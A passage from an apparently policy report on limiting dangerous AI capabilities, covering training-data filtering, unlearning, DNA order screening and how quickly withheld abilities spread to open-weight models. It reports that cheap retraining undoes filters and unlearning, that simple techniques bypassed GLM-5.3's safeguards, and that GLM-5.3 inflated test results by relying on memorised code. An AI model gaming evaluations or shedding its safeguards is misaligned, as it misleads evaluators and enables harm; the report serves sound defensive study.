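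The threshold matters because hazardous documents are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of 100 million documents are hazardous, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the others. The developer would discard 950,000 hazardous documents and almost five million harmless ones, and 50,000 hazardous documents would still get through. A stricter threshold would catch more hazardous documents but discard more ordinary science. Bengio and colleagues list cost, classification errors and damage to the quality of the dataset as the main difficulties.

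### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the whole procedure on biology related to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads). To avoid working with truly dangerous material, they substituted a public set of questions on subjects such as virology.

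Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, and about 92 per cent passed without further checks. A classifier then read the documents that contained at least two of the terms and decided which to discard. The filter used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist had flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final phase.

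Showing that a model lacked dangerous knowledge was harder than expected, because a model could beat chance on the original test without it. Always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

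The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, such as a company might do to adapt a model, didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid the safeguards added to the other models after training.

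In absolute terms, the protection is modest. The retraining text was about 1/1,800 the size of the models' original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 training steps could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be the greater obstacle, since the stand-in questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make. That is reasonable for knowledge that few people have written down, but not for material that anyone can download.

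Filtering also fails when the user supplies the information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models abstracts of biology papers that contained the answers, the models could use them. A model connected to a search engine could therefore find and apply what its developer had left out. Methods that suppress knowledge after training gave some protection against this, so the researchers recommend combining them with filtering. However, no combination withstood both retraining and supplied text. The ability to use supplied text could be useful in a hosted model, because the provider could filter out dangerous knowledge and connect the model to a restricted database only for trusted users.

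### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, which may cost hundreds of millions of dollars to repeat. Developers would therefore like to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. In one common method, the developer trains the model further so that hazardous text produces noise in its internal calculations while other text produces the same results as before.

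The model then does badly on hazardous questions, but much of the underlying knowledge seems to remain in the weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, noted that a few steps of fine-tuning could remove the safeguards then in use. They developed a safeguard that they said could withstand hundreds of steps, but O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because later tests had found that it held up poorly against retraining and damaged the model's other abilities.

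*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), the strongest follow-up on filtering, tested removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. A long article on farming may contain two sentences about a disease, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related biology. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Document filtering was much less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both methods became more effective as models grew, which is encouraging because the models that cause most concern are far larger than any in these experiments.

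Retraining the largest model to recover its medical ability took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after unlearning. After document filtering, it took only about 1.5 times as many as after unlearning, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues had found. The two teams filtered different subjects and compared filtering with different removal methods, so neither team's results show how durable filtering is in general.

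Rathi and Radford also examined the common worry that a model with no knowledge of a subject cannot learn to refuse questions about it. Their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary questions. Models whose training data was filtered by document instead of by token were worse at distinguishing medical questions from ordinary ones.

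Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with a second method. At intervals during pretraining, they adjusted the model's weights to make it worse at predicting medical text. A model with one billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for a retraining run like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. If the same multiple applied there, the cost would rise to about $2,000, which would deter a casual user but not an organised group.

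### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Biologists also use specialised models that read DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, developed the DNA model Evo 2 with the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, researchers can use the model to identify mutations that cause disease, and have used it to design working bacteriophages. These viruses infect bacteria and might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

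Evo 2's developers trained the open-weight model without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes plants, humans and other animals. As they intended, the model did poorly on human viruses.

Two teams then tested how long this would last if someone retrained the model. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that retraining on some of the excluded material improved Evo 2's predictions about it. The retrained model also became slightly better than chance at predicting one trait of a virus absent from its training data, though a specialised tool did much better. The team tested only predictions, so its results do not show whether the model could design a working virus.

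Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that retraining quickly restored some of the model's missing ability for close relatives of the viruses in the retraining data, but recovery was slower and less complete for more distant groups. They also found useful signals about excluded viruses in the model's internal calculations before retraining. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* explains that such knowledge may persist in a model's hidden layers. A developer therefore can't tell how much a filter has removed just by asking the model questions.

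Neither team had an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training pairs of protein models, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at viral tasks and barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size. When predicting how mutations change a protein, filtered models gained 99 per cent as much from being larger as unfiltered models did for non-viral proteins, but only 36 per cent as much for viral ones.

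Retraining on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. The computing cost rose from about $15 for a model with 650 million parameters to between $47 and $79 for the largest. This cost could become an obstacle for much bigger models, but biological models are usually small. The figures exclude the work of finding suitable data, most of which is public in this field. Better scores on viral proteins also do not by themselves mean that a model could be used to cause harm.

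GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that language models can also reduce the skill needed to remove safeguards from open-weight biological tools. It concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse but does not block it when both the weights and the data left out of training are public.

The researchers restricted access to some of their own work. Black and colleagues removed details of their method and share their code only on request, and Maiwald and colleagues did not release their models, filtered data or retraining code.

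### Grading biological data by risk

If retraining is cheap for anyone who has the data, restricting the data is a natural next step. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what a model could learn from the data. Riskier data would be harder to access.

| Level | What the data could help a model learn | Proposed access |
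|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Dangerous traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | Dangerous traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
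| 4 | Changes that would make possible pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening of users in advance |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they run their own code and can take out only results that have been checked. Health researchers already use such systems for pat records. The operator could forbid scientists to take out the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data, because anyone with the weights might gain much of what the model had learned from that data.

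The proposal covers only new data, since nobody can withdraw sequences that have been in public databases for years. It would do little to stop someone from undoing the filter on Evo 2. Its value lies in controlling data from future experiments that measure how particular changes affect a virus. These experiments require laboratories, money and expertise, so many more people can retrain a model than can produce the data. This makes the data more practical to control than the software.

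The scheme assumes that a model needs this kind of experimental data to acquire the most dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already use a virus's sequence alone to predict how well it will grow, and that the scheme's levels would have to change if this approach kept improving. Maiwald and colleagues provide some support for the assumption. Their medium-sized model got worse mainly at the virus families missing from its training data, and did not compensate by learning from other families.

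Scientists would face more paperwork and delays. American committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request, and applicants often have no way to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to write precise rules, with guaranteed deadlines and appeals, and to lift restrictions on a pathogen during a serious outbreak. The rules would cover private companies as well as researchers with public grants. They would also need to be similar in every country with major laboratories, since one open database could supply everybody.

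#### Checking who uses a design tool

The same checks could apply to a finished biological design tool. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering may need to be combined with controls on access to the models themselves. A developer could release a filtered version to everyone and host a complete version for scientists whose identity and employer it had confirmed. Black and colleagues point out that a model that is poor at viruses is also less useful for designing vaccines. With access to the complete version, vaccine researchers would keep the abilities that filtering removes.

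Maiwald and colleagues describe an experimental method that steers hazardous knowledge into one part of a model during training. The developer can remove that part before public release and keep the whole model for approved users, so it may not have to train two models.

User checks are harder to introduce for biological tools than for a large AI company's models. Academic groups build many of these tools and release them as open-weight models, and they have no staff to vet users or run a service around the clock. Companies that use a hosted tool also have to send their unpublished designs to someone else's server. A shared public service could vet users for small laboratories, much as Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a common research environment for those that cannot build their own.

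### Screening DNA orders

Most people who have a biological design need a company to turn it into DNA, and synthesis screening is a check at that step. The company compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences and confirms that the customer has a legitimate use. If software flags an order, an expert reviews it and may refuse to supply the material. This works whether the customer got the design from a textbook, a filtered model that someone has retrained, or a colleague.

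Much of this screening began voluntarily. Companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and its members agree to screen both orders and customers. The consortium says its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene-synthesis capacity, but that figure does not show how many companies are outside the group or how carefully each member screens. Some laboratories also make DNA on their own benchtop machines, and the manufacturer has to build any screening into the machine.

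The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. The Biden administration's 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but it would not have covered private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

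AI design tools may also weaken this check by redesigning a harmful protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the one in the database. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that several companies' screening software had missed many such proteins. They had warned the suppliers privately before publishing, and the updated software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Unlike a fix to an open-weight model, an update to the screening software applies to every later order at the companies that install it.

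### Three Chinese developers cut back hacking skills

In autumn 2026, three leading Chinese developers applied data filtering to cybersecurity. Moonshot AI announced its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, about a week after China's government proposed export controls that covered some hacking tools. Developers filter data before and during training, so Moonshot probably began filtering before the proposal appeared.

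Moonshot found that material on software flaws had spread into its general training data and the model's practice exercises. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed this material from both and kept general programming. On an internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the restricted model scored 81.0 per cent and a similar version trained without the restrictions scored 90.5 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

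The restricted model failed about twice as often, but it still succeeded on four tasks in five and did better than its predecessor. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Under this standard, the company can release a model with stronger hacking abilities whenever a rival's model already has them.

Tencent released its Hy4 model on 4 November. Sunil and Baptista report in Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company filtered out material on writing attack code, taking software apart to see how it works, and testing systems by trying to break in, but kept material on identifying and fixing flaws. They also report that Tencent's own specialists found no sign that the model gave more help with break-ins. The company promised to publish the weights later, with a report on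 its safety tests.

Alibaba filtered the data for Qwen4-Max and kept the model's weights private. When it launched the model on 16 November, it said it had removed material on carrying out attacks and kept data on detecting and repairing flaws. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026) quotes Alibaba as saying that an internal expert review had found both better defensive skills and stronger protection against offensive use. Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that Alibaba planned to release smaller versions soon, and Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* confirms that these would be open-weight. Filtering matters more for the smaller versions than for Qwen4-Max, because Alibaba can watch for attacks on a model that it hosts.

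Moonshot's result is the most informative of these because it compares versions with and without the restrictions. Tencent and Alibaba reported their experts' judgements, which are difficult to interpret without an unfiltered model's scores. Moonshot's comparison didn't test retraining, so it doesn't show how quickly a skilled attacker could restore the missing nine and a half points.

Even this much disclosure is a change for leading Chinese developers, which had published safety results for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models, or about 31, according to a finding by the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*. Ding and Anderson, writing for Bloomberg, quote Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, who called filtering "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but said no current method could remove all the risk. They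 add that Z.ai took a different approach with GLM-5.3 in August, warning organisations about flaws in their systems before it released the weights.

### Separating the harmful from the useful

Filtering works best when hazardous knowledge consists of specific facts that appear in a small share of documents, as in parts of biology. A model cannot easily work out the traits of a particular virus from general chemistry, and O'Brien and colleagues were able to remove the relevant documents without measurably reducing the model's other abilities. They suspect that filtering is much less suited to general tendencies, such as a willingness to insult people, which a model can learn from almost any text.

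Even in biology, filtering out dangerous knowledge also affects useful work. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly reduced performance in the biology they wanted to keep. The people who lose the most are those who study dangerous viruses to detect or treat them, but they are a fairly small group with identifiable employers, so a provider could vet them and give them a less filtered model.

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders use largely the same skills. Someone who finds a flaw can repair it or exploit it. Tencent's list of excluded subjects includes penetration testing and reverse engineering, which security teams do every day. Anyone who maintains software is a potential defender, so vetting them all would be far harder than vetting virologists.

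Much of the skill in hacking also comes from general programming. Moonshot's model remained good at hacking after the company removed the specialised material, probably because a model that can analyse complex code can also find where that code will fail. Removing general programming material would reduce hacking ability further, but the model would also lose much of what customers pay for.

Relearning is easier in cybersecurity too. A model can practise attacks on a test computer and get results within seconds, so someone who wants to restore the skill can generate new training data automatically. Biological experiments take days or weeks and need a laboratory. These obstacles matter less for tasks that a model can learn from existing data, as the cheap retraining of protein models showed. But for biological knowledge that only a few laboratories have produced, filtering a model's training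 data and vetting database users can reinforce each other. Hacking has no comparable store of data to protect, so a developer that wants to keep its model's best hacking skills from attackers may have to withhold the weights.

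## How fast does withheld capability spread?

Researchers compare hosted models with open-weight ones to estimate how long a withheld capability stays scarce. In late 2026, the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best public hosted models overall and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The two figures differ partly because the researchers measured the lag differently.

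### Counting the months

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available hosted model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had published a better open-weight model. A lag counted to the present grows daily and drops when a stronger open-weight model appears, so it depends on the measurement date. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

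The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses an index of cybersecurity tests from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In October, the top open-weight model on the index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with 160 points. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists hosted models with similar scores: GPT-5.4, from March, had 157 points, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both from April, had 162 and 165. GLM-5.3 therefore roughly matched the leading hosted models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

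Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). That was 113 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so the lag in cybersecurity was under four months on Raschka's launch-day count. The lag grew during the two months before Epoch's comparison. At 113 days, it was well above Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days. A likely reason is that hosted models had improved unusually fast at hacking in the spring.

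In the summer, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, with earlier hosted models (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

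The overall lag has not narrowed in the same way. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag may soon widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives a forecast of up to nine months for Chinese models, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips and American companies have made distillation harder. Z.ai has reportedly already postponed some releases.

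### Why equal scores may not mean equal ability

A model can do well on a test because it has already seen part of the answer. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had deliberately added to open-source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original program can spot the changes, but it can't do this with a bank's private software. Irregular saw the same behaviour in hosted models, so memorisation may inflate the scores of both open-weight and hosted models without much changing the lag between them.

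The measured lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. This may be because developers train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The secret tests may also cover harder subjects, so the difference does not prove that anyone cheated.

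Open-weight models also do relatively worse on long or loosely defined work. The testing company Vals had models break into simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which summarises a WIRED article, reports that a DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent of the goals and a restricted OpenAI model 81 per cent. The gap was wider in the harder exercise, where the models had to get from one company's network into another's. There the DeepSeek model achieved 21 of 31 goals and the OpenAI model 27. Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own work. No model reliably met its standards, but according to Mantell and Stewart the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

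Most comparisons use models running on a large provider's servers, but a person who downloads the weights may have only one server or one chip. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models. Mozilla put the overall lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. But the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Someone who has to keep an operation secret, and so cannot use an outside host, may therefore be much more than 4.4 months behind.

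A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability if the leaders are improving quickly. On Artificial Analysis's main index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, even though Raschka put Kimi only three months behind. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models. The lag would then be longer if measured from when a capability first appeared inside a company.

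None of this is very reassuring where one specific ability is enough to cause harm. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which their employer, Anthropic, had withheld from the public in April. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports the results of a test on the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore gave a head start of about four months on this task. Simple techniques also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of the simulated tests.

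### How followers catch up

Followers can find the necessary methods themselves. Z.ai, as quoted by noze, said that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text. Z.ai also called the model's hacking abilities "emergent", meaning they appeared as it got better at programming. A company that only wants to build a better programming assistant may therefore reproduce a hacking ability that a rival has withheld. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that the simplest explanation for the catch-up is Z.ai's own skill, because it has been developing this family of models since 2021. Distillation may also have helped, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

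Money matters less over time because training gets cheaper. Suppose a capability costs C to train today and the cost halves every h months. After t months it costs C × 2^(−t/h). An actor with a budget of B can afford it when that cost has fallen to B, which happens after:

t = h log₂(C/B)

If the capability costs $100 million and the actor's budget is $1 million, the cost must halve about 6.64 times before the actor can afford it. That takes about 53 months if the cost halves every eight months, and about 27 months if it halves every four.

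Measured rates are closer to the slower case. For their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues used an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, which means it halves every 7.6 months. Cheaper chips would speed up the spread. The price of using a finished model has also fallen quickly. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* cites Mozilla's finding that a model comparable to GPT-4 cost about $20 per million tokens to run three years ago and costs about $0.40 now.

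| What gets cheaper | Halving time | Time to become 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Training, if computation falls threefold a year | 7.6 months | 50 months |
| Training, if each dollar also buys 30 per cent more computing every year | 6.1 months | 41 months |
| Use of a model comparable to GPT-4 | 6.4 months | 42 months |

The 30 per cent figure in the table is an assumption. The last row gives the price of running a model, which does not indicate how much it costs to train one.

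These waits are many times longer than the lags that Raschka and Epoch AI measured, because the formula describes an actor who trains alone with 1 per cent of the original budget. A company with half the leader's budget waits for only one halving, or about seven and a half months at the measured rate. If that company publishes its weights, everyone else can use the model without paying to train it. A small group's wait therefore depends mostly on the budget of the richest developer willing to publish its weights.

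Individual models can also reduce the computation needed faster than the average rate. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's general index, against GPT-5's 150. A threefold annual fall would have cut the computation by less than half in that time. But Epoch marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative, and its estimate for Kimi may leave out work that Moonshot avoided by learning from other companies' models. For developers with little computing power, the computation needed may fall much more slowly than average. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from methods that save the most computation at large scale.

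When a model is cheap to run, people who could never train one can still use its capabilities. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so the weaker model's failures do not distort the result. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker can spend the savings on more attempts, which helps if failures are partly random but not if the model always gets stuck at the same step. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Hardware is also becoming less of an obstacle. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year.

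A model can become more capable after its weights are public, because anyone can write or improve the software that lets it run programs, see the results and try again. Performance also depends on how many tokens the model is allowed to use. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex with budgets of two million and ten million tokens. With the larger budget, the length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, measured by how long a human expert would need. A test that a laboratory runs on the day of release may therefore underestimate what users get from the same weights a year later. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

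### More followers and stronger leaders

Cheaper training helps leaders as well as followers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The "access effect" lets more actors afford to reach a given level of performance, and the "performance effect" lets each actor reach a higher level with the same money.

If training becomes three times as efficient, for instance, a developer with $1 million can do what used to cost $3 million, and one with $100 million can do what used to cost $300 million. The small developer gains a capability it could not afford before, but the large one still has a hundred times as much to spend. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore expect the biggest investors to keep discovering new capabilities first while older ones spread. If the best methods save more at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues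 found, the leaders' advantage could grow.

In 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave anyone with enough hardware a level of performance that only hosted models had offered that summer. By 3 December, however, Claude Fable 5.2 had 368 points on the index that Raschka used, while Kimi had 337. Whether this lead makes anyone safer depends on the danger. In a contest between attackers and defenders, a defender with the newest model may find a flaw first. But if a model can already give enough help to make a dangerous virus, a better model elsewhere does not make it less useful to the person who has it.

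The performance effect also weakens when there is a natural limit to how well a task can be done. Once a model can write a convincing fraudulent email, a more capable model can improve on it only slightly, so followers catch up completely. Tasks such as designing better AI systems have no obvious limit, so leaders may stay ahead for longer.

### Does AI spread tacit knowledge too?

An open-weight model spreads explicit knowledge as soon as people download it. It may also spread tacit knowledge, either by teaching users a skill or by doing the skilled work for them. The second way doesn't require users to learn the skill, and it is already happening in cybersecurity. Kumari describes a test in which GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, combined two known flaws into a working attack. This took eight hours of the model's work and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40. The people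 involved were security researchers who knew which flaws to give the model, so a novice might have needed longer or failed.

Users still have to do laboratory work by hand. The best evidence on whether models can teach the manual skills comes from a randomised laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which ran from June to August 2025. Nine of the 153 novices completed the core sequence of tasks, and access to models made no meaningful difference.

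So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The five individual tasks are more informative. The group with models had a higher success rate in four of them, and the largest difference was in growing living cells (69 per cent compared with 55 per cent). Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that access to models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The most likely interpretation is therefore a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with no benefit.

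The benefit in the laboratory trial was far smaller than in Zhang's trial, in which novices with models were about four times as accurate on biology problems they solved at a computer. Some of the difference may be due to tacit knowledge that text could not supply. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models in the laboratory trial had often given wrong advice, and a better model could correct that without anyone learning a new manual skill.

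Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of this size with 2026 models, which are considerably stronger. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models available when the trial began, scores 147 on Epoch AI's general index, while the leaders in October 2026 scored 169. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, reached 148 in January. The index does not measure how well models give laboratory advice, but it suggests that by early 2026 anyone could download a model about as capable as those the novices used.

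Models have also got better at interpreting photographs of physical work. Novices often need this help from an experienced colleague, who can look at the bench and point out what has gone wrong. Epoch AI tests this skill with 60 photographs of people assembling IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. Assembling furniture allows much more room for error than working with living cells, and a photograph cannot show how hard to press or how fast to pour. Still, models have begun to give help that used to require a colleague in the room, so the small benefit in the 2025 trial may understate how much models can help novices now.

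## Whom does a restriction delay?

The lag between two models does not show how long any particular user waits for access. A foreign intelligence agency might steal a withheld model within weeks, while a small hospital might wait until a supplier builds something comparable into its security software. Commey models these waits separately, putting numbers on two questions Shevlane and Dafoe asked about publication: whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and whether defenders could use it in time.

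### Two waiting times

When a laboratory restricts access to a dual-use model, both adversaries and defenders may look for a substitute. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may be able to steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through a reseller. Dispersed defenders, such as hospitals and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, often lack these options. Commey assumes that adversaries find a substitute at a constant rate of s per year and defenders at a constant rate of d. After t years, a share e^(−st) of adversaries and e^(−dt) of defenders still have no substitute. The average wait is 1/s years for adversaries and 1/d years for defenders.

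In Commey's baseline, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year (s) and defenders at 0.70 (d). Adversaries therefore wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43, a difference of four and a half months. After one year, 39 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders still have no substitute.

To compare access over the whole future, Commey gives later years less weight, using a discount rate r. Someone who finds a substitute at time T then has access worth e^(−rT)/r. Averaging over all possible waits gives:

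Adversaries' access = s / (r(s + r))

Defenders' access = d / (r(d + r))

The fraction s/(s + r) rises with s, so adversaries get more access than defenders exactly when s is greater than d. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders 1.90, out of a possible 2.86. These are averages, and a given defender still has a d/(s + d), or 42 per cent, chance of finding a substitute before a given adversary.

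*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that, according to most assessments, China either already has models as good at hacking as the new American ones or will have them in slightly under a year. The latter estimate is a rough real-world match for Commey's average wait of 1.05 years. If China already has such models, an American restriction does not deny the Chinese state the capability, but it still delays some defenders.

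### Why a faster adversary does not settle the matter

Release gives everyone access at once, so it benefits only those who would otherwise still be waiting. After one year in the baseline, that group includes 39 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders. If the model were equally useful to both groups, release would add more to defence than to attack.

The model may not be equally useful to adversaries and defenders. Commey's baseline values it at 1.10 units to an adversary and 0.95 to a defender. Multiplying these values by the shares still waiting after a year gives a gain of 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. After three months, the gains are 0.87 for adversaries and 0.80 for defenders, and adversaries gain more until about the seventh month. Someone who fears an attack in the next few months and someone planning for next year could therefore draw opposite conclusions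 from the same figures. Commey also adds a benefit for defenders when many of them take part, because they protect different software. If that benefit is large enough, defenders gain more from the start.

Defenders may also find substitutes faster than adversaries do. If defenders found them at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, release would add 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders after one year.

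Low-skilled attackers gain the most from release. They cannot steal weights or run a distillation campaign, so almost none of them would find a substitute within a year. In a hypothetical population of 100 sophisticated groups, 1,000 low-skilled attackers and 10,000 defenders, a year after release 39 of the groups, nearly all the low-skilled attackers and about 5,000 defenders would have a capability they would otherwise still lack. Whether release does more good than harm depends on how much damage each attacker does and how much each defender prevents, which waiting times don't measure.

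A developer can try to hold back low-skilled attackers by releasing weights with safeguards. Commey assumes that sophisticated users remove these safeguards, but that the safeguards still prevent 62 per cent of low-skilled misuse and make defenders 13 per cent less effective. The 62 per cent figure may be optimistic, given how easily simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards.

Commey then compares four policies: permanent controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. Early access for defenders does best with the baseline parameters, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Across 2,048 other combinations of parameters, immediate release with safeguards does best in 44 per cent, early access for defenders in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent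 and minimally restricted release in 7 per cent.

These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access does best almost as often as safeguarded release. The pattern within the ranges is more informative. The share of cases in which controlled access does best rises from 13 per cent when adversaries are fastest to find substitutes to 25 per cent when they are slowest, and from 2.5 per cent when low-skilled misuse is least harmful to 38 per cent when it is most harmful. In this model, the case for keeping control depends more on low-skilled attackers than on the sophisticated ones who dominate debates about foreign rivals.

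### A head start for selected defenders

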